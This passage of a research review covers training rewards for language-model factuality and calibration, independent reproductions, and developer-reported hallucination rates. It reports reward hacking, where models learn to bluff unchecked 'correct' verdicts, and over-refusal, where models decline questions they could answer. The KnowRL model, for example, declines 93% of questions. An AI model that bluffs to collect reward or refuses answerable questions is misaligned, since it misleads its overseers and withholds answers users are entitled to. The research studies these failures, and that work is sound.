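The additional refusals on PopQA lost the model about an eighth of its right answers. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have lost about half, so the refusals fell mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model had not forgotten the facts. But it was still wrong on most of the PopQA questions it attempted.

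The graded VERISCORE reward also reduced wrong answers on PopQA, to 43.6%, while DPO reduced them only to 65.2%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the graded reward had much less effect than Binary RAR. It reduced wrong answers from 82.2% to 73.0%, while Binary RAR reduced them to 46.6%.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train a model with a reward of 2 points for a right answer, 1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected value of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which exceeds the 1 point for refusing only when *p* is above two thirds. The model also earns a point for following the correct format or loses one for breaking it. GPT-4o-mini splits the chain of thought into claims and checks them against a knowledge base, which adds between 0 and 1 point depending on the share of claims that pass.

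On 300 SimpleQA questions, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Right answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions, which is too few to show whether the model refused the right questions. Answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeded two thirds, so the model should have declined nearly everything, but it attempted 59% of the questions. Amatya and colleagues found that the released model declines most SimpleQA questions, which automatically raises its score because the metric excludes refusals.

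Most of the effect came from the reward for the final answer. Without the check on the chain of thought, 60.7% of answers were wrong, only slightly more than with it. On a Chinese version of the test, removing the check reduced wrong answers from 58.3% to 41.0%, mainly because the model refused more often. When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for refusing from 1 to −1, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose to 78.7%, about where they had started. Refusing then received the same reward as a wrong answer, so the model did better to guess whenever it had any chance of being right.

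### When reinforcement learning teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examine rewards that give points for one kind of answer without checking it. In one task, a model must say whether a Python function is correct. If it calls the function buggy, it must supply an input that makes the function fail, and it earns *r* points if a program confirms the failure. If it calls the function correct, it earns *b* points without any check, so it can bluff by calling a buggy function correct and still earn the points.

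If the model's attempts to expose a bug succeed with probability *p*, an attempt earns *pr* on average. In a group with both kinds of answer, GRPO therefore favors honest attempts when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

One of the code models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before training, so the reward for an honest success had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, mostly with 3-billion-parameter models on logic and code. No run above the threshold ended in near-total bluffing.

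Runs just below the threshold could end in honesty or bluffing, depending on whether honest attempts improved enough with practice before bluffs displaced them. In the logic task, with a ratio of 0.95, four runs first shifted towards bluffing and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68–85% of the relevant problems. Four control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so the model had no incentive to improve its attempts. All four collapsed into bluffing.

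Increasing the reward for honest attempts does not always help. At a ratio of 3, the two code models reported bugs too often and judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct, compared with 80% and 74% before training. In the logic runs that collapsed into bluffing, the models had not lost the distinction between the two kinds of problem, since a probe trained on the original model's activations still separated them well.

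A model penalized for wrong answers can learn to say "I don't know" even when it does know, because declining is safe and needs no check. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a small model 1 point for a right answer to a grade-school math problem, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering and declining would score the same on average at a penalty of about 2.3. In one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems.

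A penalty of 9 corresponds to OpenAI's threshold of 0.9. A perfect test-taker would answer every problem on which it was more than 90% sure, and a model that is right 70% of the time probably has many such problems. The trained model instead declined almost everything. OpenAI's formula describes the best response to a score, but training with GRPO may not produce it, because an update on one question also changes the answers to others. In the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov had more success when they started with a large reward for honest attempts and reduced it once the model had improved.

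They did not study long factual answers, but a reward that counts only contradictions has a similar flaw, since the model is also rewarded for claims that cannot be checked against any document.

### Scoring the confidence itself

Instead of choosing between answering and declining, a model can say how sure it is, and training can reward accurate confidence. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

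$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$$

which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. For an answer that is 40% likely to be right, stating 40% costs 0.24 on average and stating 90% costs 0.49. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds this score to the usual reward for correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models' confidence less accurate, while the combined reward improved both confidence and accuracy.

A long answer contains many claims, so a single confidence score is not enough. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as calibrated if people who read its text can give accurate probabilities for the answers to related questions. For example, a clinical note might state a 60% chance of one condition and name two alternatives, so that a doctor can weigh the treatments.

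Training has two stages. In the first, the base model writes many paragraphs on the same subject, and a second model summarizes them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary expresses high confidence in Alt-J and mentions Blur as unlikely. The base model is then trained to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, a simulated reader uses the text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The reward is −0.51 if that probability is 60% and −3.0 if it is 5%. The expected reward is highest when the probabilities are accurate.

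Band and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B became significantly better calibrated than models fine-tuned for factuality, with similar accuracy, in both human and automated evaluations. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies, neither of which was part of training.

Phrases such as "I am fairly sure" are hard for a program to use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoVeC*, therefore train a model to write a confidence score after each sentence, from 0 to 10. They first fine-tune it to use the format, then apply GRPO or DPO. For GRPO, a checker rates each sentence's accuracy *f* from 0 to 1, and the main part of the reward rises with the average of

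$$f\log c+(1-f)\log(1-c)$$

where *c* is the stated score divided by ten. A false sentence marked 9 gets −2.30, but a false sentence marked 2 gets −0.22, which is better than the −0.69 for a true sentence marked 5. The confidence reward does not directly discourage false statements as long as the model marks them as doubtful. Zhang and colleagues add smaller rewards for informativeness and format, and report that neither the length nor the factual accuracy of the answers suffered.

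The DPO version trains on pairs of answers with identical sentences. The preferred copy has the checker's scores and the rejected copy has random wrong ones, so the model learns only about confidence from each pair. The table compares both versions with LUQ, an earlier method that estimates confidence from repeated samples, on biographies written by Llama-3-8B. The correlation measures how well the scores rank sentences by accuracy.

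| | Brier score (lower is better) | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, fine-tuning only | 0.166 | 0.59 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 0.101 | 0.69 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.092 | 0.67 |

Reinforcement learning halved the Brier score, but LUQ is not trained to match its scores to the checker's scale, so correlation is the fairer comparison. The gain in correlation is modest. LoVeC's clearer advantage is speed, because it needs only one answer and was about 20 times faster. The two methods seem to capture different information, since combining them raised the correlation by about 0.05 on average.

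### Admitting gaps in a long answer

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) teaches a model to say which facts it lacks, without stating numerical confidence. GPT-4o splits the model's own answers into claims and checks them against retrieved passages. It then rewrites some of the false claims as admissions, so that a wrong date of birth becomes "I am not sure when she was born", and combines these admissions with the supported claims in a new answer. Admissions can make up only a chosen share of the new answer's claims. At 20%, an answer with 16 supported claims and ten false ones would keep all 16, turn four of the false ones into admissions and drop the other six.

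Yang and colleagues first train the model on these corrected answers. For the DPO stage, they also create bad examples that keep the false claims and express doubt about facts the model had right. They rank the corrected answer above the original and the original above the bad example, which gives three preference pairs per prompt.

On biographies, Mistral-7B's false claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5 per answer, and its correct claims fell from 17.7 to 12.3. The new answers also had 6.3 expressions of uncertainty each. To check whether these were justified, Yang and colleagues turned each one into a short question and asked the model to answer it. The model failed in 80.7% of cases, so most of its uncertainty was justified. On LongFact, it failed in only 54.6% of cases. The other expressions of uncertainty either concerned facts it could state correctly when asked or were too vague to count.

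LoGU's factual accuracy leaves expressions of uncertainty out of the calculation. The published counts for Mistral-7B show how much this matters:

| | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 38.8% | 86.2% |
| LoGU, uncertain claims dropped | 65.4% | 91.3% |
| LoGU, uncertain claims counted as unsupported | 48.9% | 74.6% |
| LoGU, uncertain claims counted as true | 74.0% | 92.9% |

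The biographies improve under every rule for how the checker treats an admission of doubt. On LongFact, the same answers score either five points higher than the originals or almost 12 points lower, depending on the rule.

Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), expresses the doubt in the chain of thought instead. VERISCORE checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step is tagged "reliable" if a large enough share of them is supported, or "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then revises the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, removing or softening the rest without adding facts. The model learns to produce both the tagged reasoning and the revised answer, so it needs no checker after training. In a further stage, smaller models can learn from a larger one already trained this way.

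GPT-5's revisions raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8% in a check of 1,000 training examples. The table shows F1@K, averaged over five sets of long-form questions.

| | Before training | Trained on revised answers, without tags | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 67.8 | 71.8 |

Revised answers alone account for a good part of the gain, and the tags add another three to four points. The tags also influence what the model writes. Answers became longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" tags to "reliable", and shorter when they did the reverse.

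The final answers of the Qwen models were 56–63% shorter than before, while their reasoning shrank much less. F1 gives no credit for detail beyond its target number of claims, so a reader who wants a thorough account could lose more than the score reflects. The answer also contains no tags, so the reader can't tell where the model considered a doubtful claim and removed it.

### What caution costs the reader

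Training a model to be more cautious helps the reader only if an error does enough harm relative to the benefit of one correct claim or answer. The table gives the break-even ratio of harm to benefit, calculated from the results above. The reader gains when the actual ratio is higher.

| | Correct ones lost | Wrong ones removed | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR on PopQA, per 100 questions | 2.4 | 44.4 | 0.05 |
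| Binary RAR on GPQA, per 100 questions | 4.6 | 21.7 | 0.21 |
| LoGU on biographies, per answer | 5.4 | 21.4 | 0.25 |
| LoGU on LongFact, per answer | 6.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

On the first three tests, the training benefits almost any reader. On LongFact, where the original answers were already 86% correct, it helps only if an error does nearly three times as much harm as a correct claim does good. That may be true for drug doses but probably isn't for background reading. The calculation gives no value to the admissions, which can tell a reader what to look up.

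Blanket caution lowers F1 much more. *Only Say What You Know* reports that training models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong cut the average F1 score of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 30.2 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 24.2. Refusing a whole question because some of the claims would be wrong also discards the correct ones.

Human ratings suggest that readers find answers more helpful when they express some uncertainty. Yang and colleagues had annotators rate original answers, answers from a model that was simply told to express uncertainty, and LoGU answers with uncertainty ratios of 20% and 60%. The 20% answers were rated most helpful, though slightly less fluent than the originals. Annotators said it was useful to learn that the model lacked an essential fact, such as a date of birth. At 60%, helpfulness and fluency dropped noticeably.

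Helpfulness ratings don't show whether people believe fewer false things. The human evaluation by Band and colleagues comes closer, because it measures how accurate readers' probability estimates are after they read the text. Those estimates were more accurate when answers included stated confidence than when they were unqualified answers from models fine-tuned for factuality. But the study used Llama 2 7B, which makes far more errors than current systems. Hedges from a more accurate model are more likely to cast doubt on true claims, so the 20% hedging that annotators liked in 2024 could now be too much.

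## Do the gains hold up when others test them?

Most results so far come from the groups that designed the methods, and each group used its own base model, questions and checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, the graded reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (which they call FactGRPO), and a newer method called FAITH. They tried to repeat each original experiment, then trained the same model separately with each method and compared the results on the same questions. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any method, and on the shared questions none of the trained models was substantially better than the untrained one.

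Some of the reruns did not match the originals closely, so their results count less against the methods. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about differences between the papers and the released code, but only the FAITH group had replied by publication.

### Repeating the original experiments

The rows in this table use different measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

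| | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision compared with standard training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3-8B model, F1@100 | +7.3 points | +2.7 points |
| FactAlign, Gemma-2B trained again, F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
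| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, AlpacaFact precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH without retrieval, precision on questions the model seems to know | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

FLAME was the most expensive to repeat because it required training four versions of Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues had not released their code or reward models, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes. They also used a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. FLAME again produced more accurate biographies than standard training, mainly because its preference training reduced precision less. Standard preference training lowered precision from 53.9% to 51.6%, while FLAME's lowered it from 54.6% to 54.2%.

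Lin and colleagues also found that FLAME did not reduce overall quality, but this result did not reproduce. GPT-4 Turbo rated FLAME's answers above those from standard training only 37.7% of the time. FLAME was already behind before preference training. Its win rate was 19.3% after its supervised stage, compared with 26.1% after the standard supervised stage. The substitutes may explain part of the gap.

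FactAlign gave the clearest positive result. On 190 prompts, the released Llama-3-8B model made fewer unsupported claims per answer than its base model (12.0 against 14.7) and more supported ones (32.4 against 30.5). The 2.7-point gain in F1@100 (confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2) is unlikely to be noise. The gain was 3.1 points when the checker used Wikipedia instead of web search.

Retraining FactAlign on Gemma-2B lowered F1@100 from 42.8 to 40.1. But this run left out the ordinary preference data that Huang and Chen mix in, and their own version without that data had not improved either. The rerun therefore confirms one of their ablations more than it contradicts their main result.

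KnowRL's published accuracy gain held up when retested, but it means little because the measure counts only the questions the model answers. The released model declined 93% of 500 questions, compared with 10% before training, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

KnowRL's training was also fragile. With the settings in the paper, including a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, the model refused only 0.2% of questions in the last part of training. With the released code's learning rate, which is ten times higher, the model ended up refusing almost everything. It did the same when Amatya and colleagues used the paper's settings but skipped the supervised stage.

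The FactGRPO rerun is too small to test the original result. It ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and trained only a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter), not the model's own. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model had barely begun to learn what is rewarded. Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points, compared with about 20 in the original, and the number of supported claims fell. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a much smaller gain, and they say the run tests a tenth of the training budget rather than the method.

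FAITH, which Dong and colleagues published in 2026, aims to make a model answer in line with what it knows. The model answers each training question several times, and the consistency of its answers helps show its state, meaning whether it knows the answer and whether its responses reflect that knowledge. A second model learns to predict this state, and the prediction goes into the prompt. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward between −2 and +2 based on the state, and a final stage corrects the answers with retrieved documents.

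Amatya and colleagues reran every stage of FAITH except the last, because the training data for that stage was not available in time. Dong and colleagues report a gain of 1.2 points without the retrieval stage and about 10 points with it, so most of FAITH's published improvement seems to come from retrieval. In the rerun, the model almost never declined to answer, although the second model classed 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the test set.

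### One base model and one set of questions

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with each method, again using low-rank adapters. VERISCORE checked the biographies and AlpacaFact answers, and GPT-4o graded TruthfulQA. F1@20 in the table counts only claims that a language model labeled relevant. In the three score columns for long answers, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the untrained model.

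| | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1@20, relevant claims | AlpacaFact precision | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 32.5 | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 32.4 | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 32.6 | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1%* | 29.1* | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 34.2* | 62.4% | 23.1% |
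| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 3.6* | 10.1%* | 17.0% |

Only two results are significantly better than the untrained model's. FAITH has higher precision on relevant claims in biographies (37.2% against 28.3%), but its biographies are about three words long. Its supervised stage trains on short answers to quiz questions, so the model learned to give short answers to everything.

The reward probably did not cause FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in F1@20 on relevant claims. With all claims counted, F1@20 rose from 37.0 for the untrained model to 39.4 after FactGRPO's supervised stage, then fell to 38.3 after reinforcement learning.

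That supervised stage also made the model much less likely to decline short questions. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the untrained model gave 34 right answers and 154 wrong ones and declined the rest. The FactGRPO model gave 52 right answers and 534 wrong ones, and the results after the supervised stage alone were almost the same. FAITH declined none and gave 951 wrong answers.

For every method that Amatya and colleagues could split into stages, the preference training or reinforcement learning that followed supervised fine-tuning changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and long-form scores by less than three points. None of these changes was significant.

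### What the comparison can rule out

The test could detect a difference of 1.7 points on one measure, so it would have detected gains of 20 points. This is good evidence that the five methods do not give large gains when someone trains an 8-billion-parameter model with a small adapter and a limited budget. It is also a reason not to use the published figures to predict what a new user will get.

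The experiment by Amatya and colleagues provides much less evidence about full training runs, because most of the trained models had not learned to score well on their own rewards. The experiment scored every model's long or short answers with the different methods' rewards. On FLAME's reward, the untrained model scored higher than the FLAME model, and on KnowRL's reward, the untrained and KnowRL models did not differ significantly. The FactGRPO model scored higher than the others on its own reward only because they did not use the required format. If training has not raised a reward, the experiment cannot show whether raising it makes a model more accurate.

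Amatya and colleagues instead see these results as evidence that the rewards favor format, length or brevity over factuality. Their examples of filler claims support this interpretation for FactGRPO, but weak training would also explain why the scores hardly changed.

FLAME had a further disadvantage in the shared comparison. It is designed to avoid training a model on another model's knowledge, but Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that Llama-2-70B had written for the earlier experiment.

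Each method also had only one training run, so the study does not show how much results vary by chance. All four test sets are in English, and larger models may respond differently. The study does not cover Binary RAR or the rubric-based rewards.

### How the target K changes the score

Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in a pool of answers, so the target changes whenever someone adds a model to the pool. Amatya and colleagues rescored one set of biographies using K values from five different pools. The answers came from an earlier scoring round, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

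| | K = 5 | K = 14 | K = 20 | K = 23 | K = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.2 | 39.8 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 33.1 |
| FLAME | 43.5 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 32.6 |
| FactGRPO | 46.4 | 43.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 | 34.7 |
| FAITH | 16.4 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The K value of 5 comes from a pool with five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median. The untrained model's score varies by 11 points across the table, even though its answers are identical. The methods stay in the same order, so K matters more for comparing F1 scores from different papers than for comparing models within one paper.

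Whether a small gain is significant can still depend on K. Adding the final FactGRPO run to the pool would raise K for biographies from 20 to 23. With K at 23, the run's 1.7-point gain on relevant claims is no longer significant, so Amatya and colleagues kept K fixed and reported both results.

### The graded and binary rewards on five models

*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) also reran both methods, training five models with the graded reward and with Binary RAR as baselines for its own method. It scored the results with VERISCORE on five sets of long-form questions, with K as each set's median number of supported claims. The table shows the averages.

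| | F1: before | Graded | Binary | Precision: before | Graded | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

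Both rewards raised F1 for the Llama models but barely changed it for the Qwen models. Precision changed by less than 2.5 points in every case. The Llama gains came from recall, which rose from 67.7% to 80.6% for Llama-3.1-8B with the graded reward. That model made more supported claims, but also more unsupported ones.

This is clearest on Factory-Hard, the set of especially difficult questions. With the graded reward, Llama-3.1-8B's precision, the share of its claims that were supported, fell from 58.9% to 50.1%, yet its F1, the main measure, rose from 54.2 to 61.0.

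Chen, Asai and colleagues, who designed Binary RAR, found that training with it raised the share of supported claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies from 18.1% to 53.5%. In the rerun, however, the share fell from 26.3% to 23.2%.

### Why the same reward gives different results

Four groups have now trained models with some version of the graded reward, including Chen, Asai and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for Binary RAR. The table shows how the precision of biographies changed.

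| Trained by | Model | Training | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 3,700 steps | 25.9% → 47.1% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 1,000 steps | 23.8% → 48.3% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-8B | Not stated | 30.7% → 29.7% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Llama-3.1-8B | Not stated | 41.4% → 44.2% |
| Amatya and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 400 steps, adapter only | 35.8% → 36.9% |

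The amount of training most likely explains the difference in gains. The two runs with at least 1,000 steps gained more than 20 points, while the run with 400 steps gained about one. Steps differ in size between studies, so this comparison is rough.

The Binary RAR reruns in *Only Say What You Know* also look undertrained. In the original experiment, the method cut the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies by more than half. In the rerun, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6% and recall rose from 65.2% to 66.1%, so the biographies probably contained about as many claims as before. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

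That makes the result of Chen, Asai and colleagues for the graded reward more convincing. They were testing a competitor to their own method and still found a gain of almost 25 points, although overall answer quality fell sharply. Their result is the best independent evidence that this kind of reward can greatly improve precision.

The gains also depend on how well the base model does before training. In the tests by Chen, Asai and colleagues, most of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies lacked support, so the model could improve a lot by leaving out doubtful ones. In *Only Say What You Know*, the Llama models started with recall of 63–68% and could raise F1 by saying more. The Qwen models had less room to do this because their recall started at 75–80%.

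Differences in measurement are large but explain less of the disagreement. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured a biography precision of 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training, while Amatya and colleagues measured 35.8%. Different search results, checker models and answer lengths could contribute to this gap, which is almost half the published gain. But each group used the same checker before and after training, so a checker that is simply more lenient would raise both scores, not reduce a gain of 20 points to one point.

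### What developers report about deployed models

Most of these experiments use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The main evidence for the larger systems that people use every day is what their developers publish about them.

For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI had a language model with web access check answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The models could also search the web. OpenAI published these results:

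| | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures imply that an average answer from gpt-5-thinking has about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims than one from o3, and 0.5 fewer correct ones. The tradeoff is worse for gpt-5-main, which has about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o and 0.9 fewer correct ones, though its shorter answers may have been a deliberate choice of style.

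Better use of search may explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. OpenAI also tested the models on biographies and LongFact questions with browsing switched off, and gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

These results don't show that claim-level rewards work, because OpenAI does not say it used them. OpenAI says in the system card that its training focused on reducing hallucinations, both when the model browses and when it relies on its own knowledge, but the sections on training and hallucination do not name a claim-level reward. OpenAI is more specific about other problems, saying that it used a score for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as a reward and that it rewarded the model for admitting when it could not complete a task.

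Later figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy prompts, conversations in which users had reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the others. OpenAI chose these prompts because models often fail on them, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

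The update reports error rates for claims and for whole answers but not the number of correct claims, so readers can't tell how much detail the answers lost. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's and scored higher. This suggests that shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, at least in medicine.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports factuality results only for conversations in which users had flagged errors. The two measures are whether an answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI says Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither measure counts the errors in an answer. The sections on training and hallucination in both 2026 documents do not mention a claim-level reward.

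OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI later changed the figures on the page to 2% and 9.4%, then restored the original ones. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and configurations. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card contains barely any details about this test and omits the number of test items.

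*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists the model's results on short questions. The model answered 70.2% correctly on SimpleQA Verified. On a harder set of 100 questions, it answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. These scores measure how many facts a model can recall, not how many false claims it makes in a long answer.

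Baichuan's medical model allows a more direct test because its developers describe their claim-level penalty and compare versions trained with and without it.
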